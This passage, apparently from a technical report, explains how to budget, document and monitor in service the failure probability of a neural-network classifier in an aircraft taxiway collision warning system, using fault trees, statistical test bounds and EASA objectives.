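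When the work is divided between two car standards, the failure budgets can end up in different documents. Suppose a braking function has hardware that fails at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the manufacturer accepts a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for pedestrians that the network misses. Each figure meets its own target, and the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Only a combined fault tree shows that making the hardware ten times better would lower this total by about 8%.

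### Bringing the taxiway warning under its target

The hardware uses the entire 10⁻⁵ per hour allowed in the taxiway tree, so improving the classifier alone cannot create any margin. The hardware is also easier to improve. A dead camera sends no picture, and a self-test can detect most such faults and alert the crew to keep their own lookout. If the test catches 90% of hardware failures, the rate of unannounced failures falls to 10⁻⁶ per hour. That leaves 9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for the classifier, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per demand at 0.5 demands an hour.

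| Design | Total per hour | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | |
| Self-test only | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 90% of hardware faults detected |
| Self-test and a longer test of the classifier | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 166,000 crossings without a miss |
| Self-test, and system off in low sun | 0.93 × 10⁻⁵ | Low sun causes five sixths of the misses |
| Self-test and a separate radar | 0.6 × 10⁻⁵ | Radar finds 90% of the vehicles that the camera misses |

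If the bound of 10⁻⁴ came from 30,000 crossings without a miss, the longer test needs more than five times as many crossings. Even a network with a true miss probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶, well within the requirement, would have less than an even chance of completing 166,000 crossings without a miss.

Switching the system off in certain conditions makes it somewhat less available. Developers cannot multiply the old bound by one sixth, because a bound on the total doesn't show how the misses divide between conditions. They have to test the remaining conditions separately, with the same 166,000 crossings, or count the misses in each condition in a larger test. The system also needs a reliable way to recognise low sun. An ordinary program can calculate the sun's position from the time, the place and the aircraft's heading, which is easier than judging glare from the image.

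To meet the target, the radar must detect at least 82% of the vehicles that the camera misses. Its detection rate across all vehicles may be much higher than its rate on these, because the same vehicles can be hard for both sensors. For example, a radar that finds 99% of ordinary vehicles may find fewer than 82% of the low baggage trailers that the camera misses.

Engineers can also change the severity of the failure, as with the aircraft braking aid. If the crew are responsible for watching the taxiway and the system only assists them, a lost warning may count as minor. The ceiling on its probability then becomes 10⁻³, and the original design passes by a factor of 17. This holds only if crews keep watching. EASA warns that human operators may over-trust AI systems, and months of correct warnings would encourage that.

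The hardware rate in the sum is a best estimate from field data, while the classifier's figure is an upper bound. After 30,000 crossings without a miss, an assessor who began with all values of p equally likely would expect p to be about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. Using this value instead of the bound would lower the original total from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. Both totals fail the target, but in a closer case the choice would decide the result. EASA's request for conservative estimates favours the bound. If a tree has ten learned components, each with a 95% bound, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 50%. Using 99.5% bounds limits this chance to 5%, but each component then needs 5.3/p error-free demands instead of 3/p.

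### What to write beside the classifier's number

A classifier's entry of "10⁻⁴ per demand" can't be interpreted without a description of the test that produced it, whereas a camera's entry of "10⁻⁵ per hour" means roughly the same in every aircraft that uses the camera in similar conditions. The record for the taxiway warning might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | Vehicle crosses ahead and the crew get no warning in time to stop |
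| Value and confidence | At most 10⁻⁴ per crossing with 95% confidence, from 30,000 independent crossings without a miss |
| Profile | Crossings drawn at random from a year of taxiing at 60 named airports, by day and night |
| Demand rate | 0.5 crossings per flight hour in the same recordings |
| Model version | Checksum of the weights, image-preparation code, camera type, processor |
| Validity | Two years, ending early after retraining, a new camera, new airports or an alarm from monitoring |

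A later reader can use the profile to check whether the failure probability applies to a new route. An airline that starts flying to an airport with frequent snow cannot reuse the entry, even if snow is within the operational design domain. The record should also include the demand rate for the same reason. At an airport with two crossings an hour, the classifier's branch is four times as large, even though the network is unchanged.

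The model version has to include more than the weights. Developers often round a network's weights to fewer digits so that the network runs faster on the flight computer, and the rounded network is a different function with a slightly different error region. Cima and colleagues consider it fundamental that performance guarantees still hold when the network moves from the development computer to the aircraft. The simplest way to ensure this is to run the final test on the aircraft's own processor and software, or to repeat enough of it there to show that the outputs match.

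The classifier's failure probability should have an expiry date because the operational profile drifts. Hardware failure rates seldom have one. The two-year limit in the example is a judgement about how quickly airports change, and monitoring can show whether it was right.

### Checking the assumed rate in service

EASA covers this period with two more objectives. Under SA-02, applicants decide which data to record to detect shrinking safety margins and confirm that the design assumptions still hold. Under SA-03, they define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance, but the paper does not specify the numbers.

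For the taxiway warning, suppose 200 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year and together meet 300,000 crossing vehicles, or 75,000 a quarter. If the miss probability is exactly 10⁻⁴, the fleet misses 7.5 vehicles a quarter on average, and an alarm set at 13 misses a quarter goes off by chance in about 4% of quarters. If the miss probability doubles, the alarm goes off in 73% of quarters, so most changes of that size are detected within half a year. At 10⁻⁴, a single aircraft would average one miss in nearly seven years, so only fleet-wide counting is useful. The calculation treats misses as independent, so several on one evening at one airport should count as a single event for the statistics, though each is a real hazard.

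The main practical problem, however, is that misses are silent. If crews notice and report only 40% of them, the expected number of reports at the assumed rate is three a quarter. Even if the miss probability tripled, the alarm would go off in only about one quarter in eight. The operator therefore needs an independent record of the vehicles. Where airports track vehicles by transponder, the operator can compare those tracks with the aircraft's log. Elsewhere, people can review a random sample of recordings, which also gives an estimate of the share of misses that crews report.

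The conditions can be monitored faster than the errors, because counting them does not require knowing the right answer. If the safety case assumes that 1% of crossings happen in low sun, about 25 of 2,500 crossings should do so, give or take five. A share of 2% would produce about 50. The fleet meets 2,500 vehicles in three days. Low sun varies with the season and the weather, so the count should be compared with the same weeks of the reference year, and a reliable result takes longer than three days but much less than a year. This monitoring cannot count conditions that nobody has defined.

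EASA suggests repeating the initial safety analysis with service data to evaluate a loss of margin. If low sun causes five sixths of the misses and becomes twice as common, the miss probability rises from 10⁻⁴ to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, and the rate for the classifier's branch of the tree rises from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The operator may have to switch the system off in low sun until developers have retrained the network. The retrained version needs its own test and a new entry in the tree.
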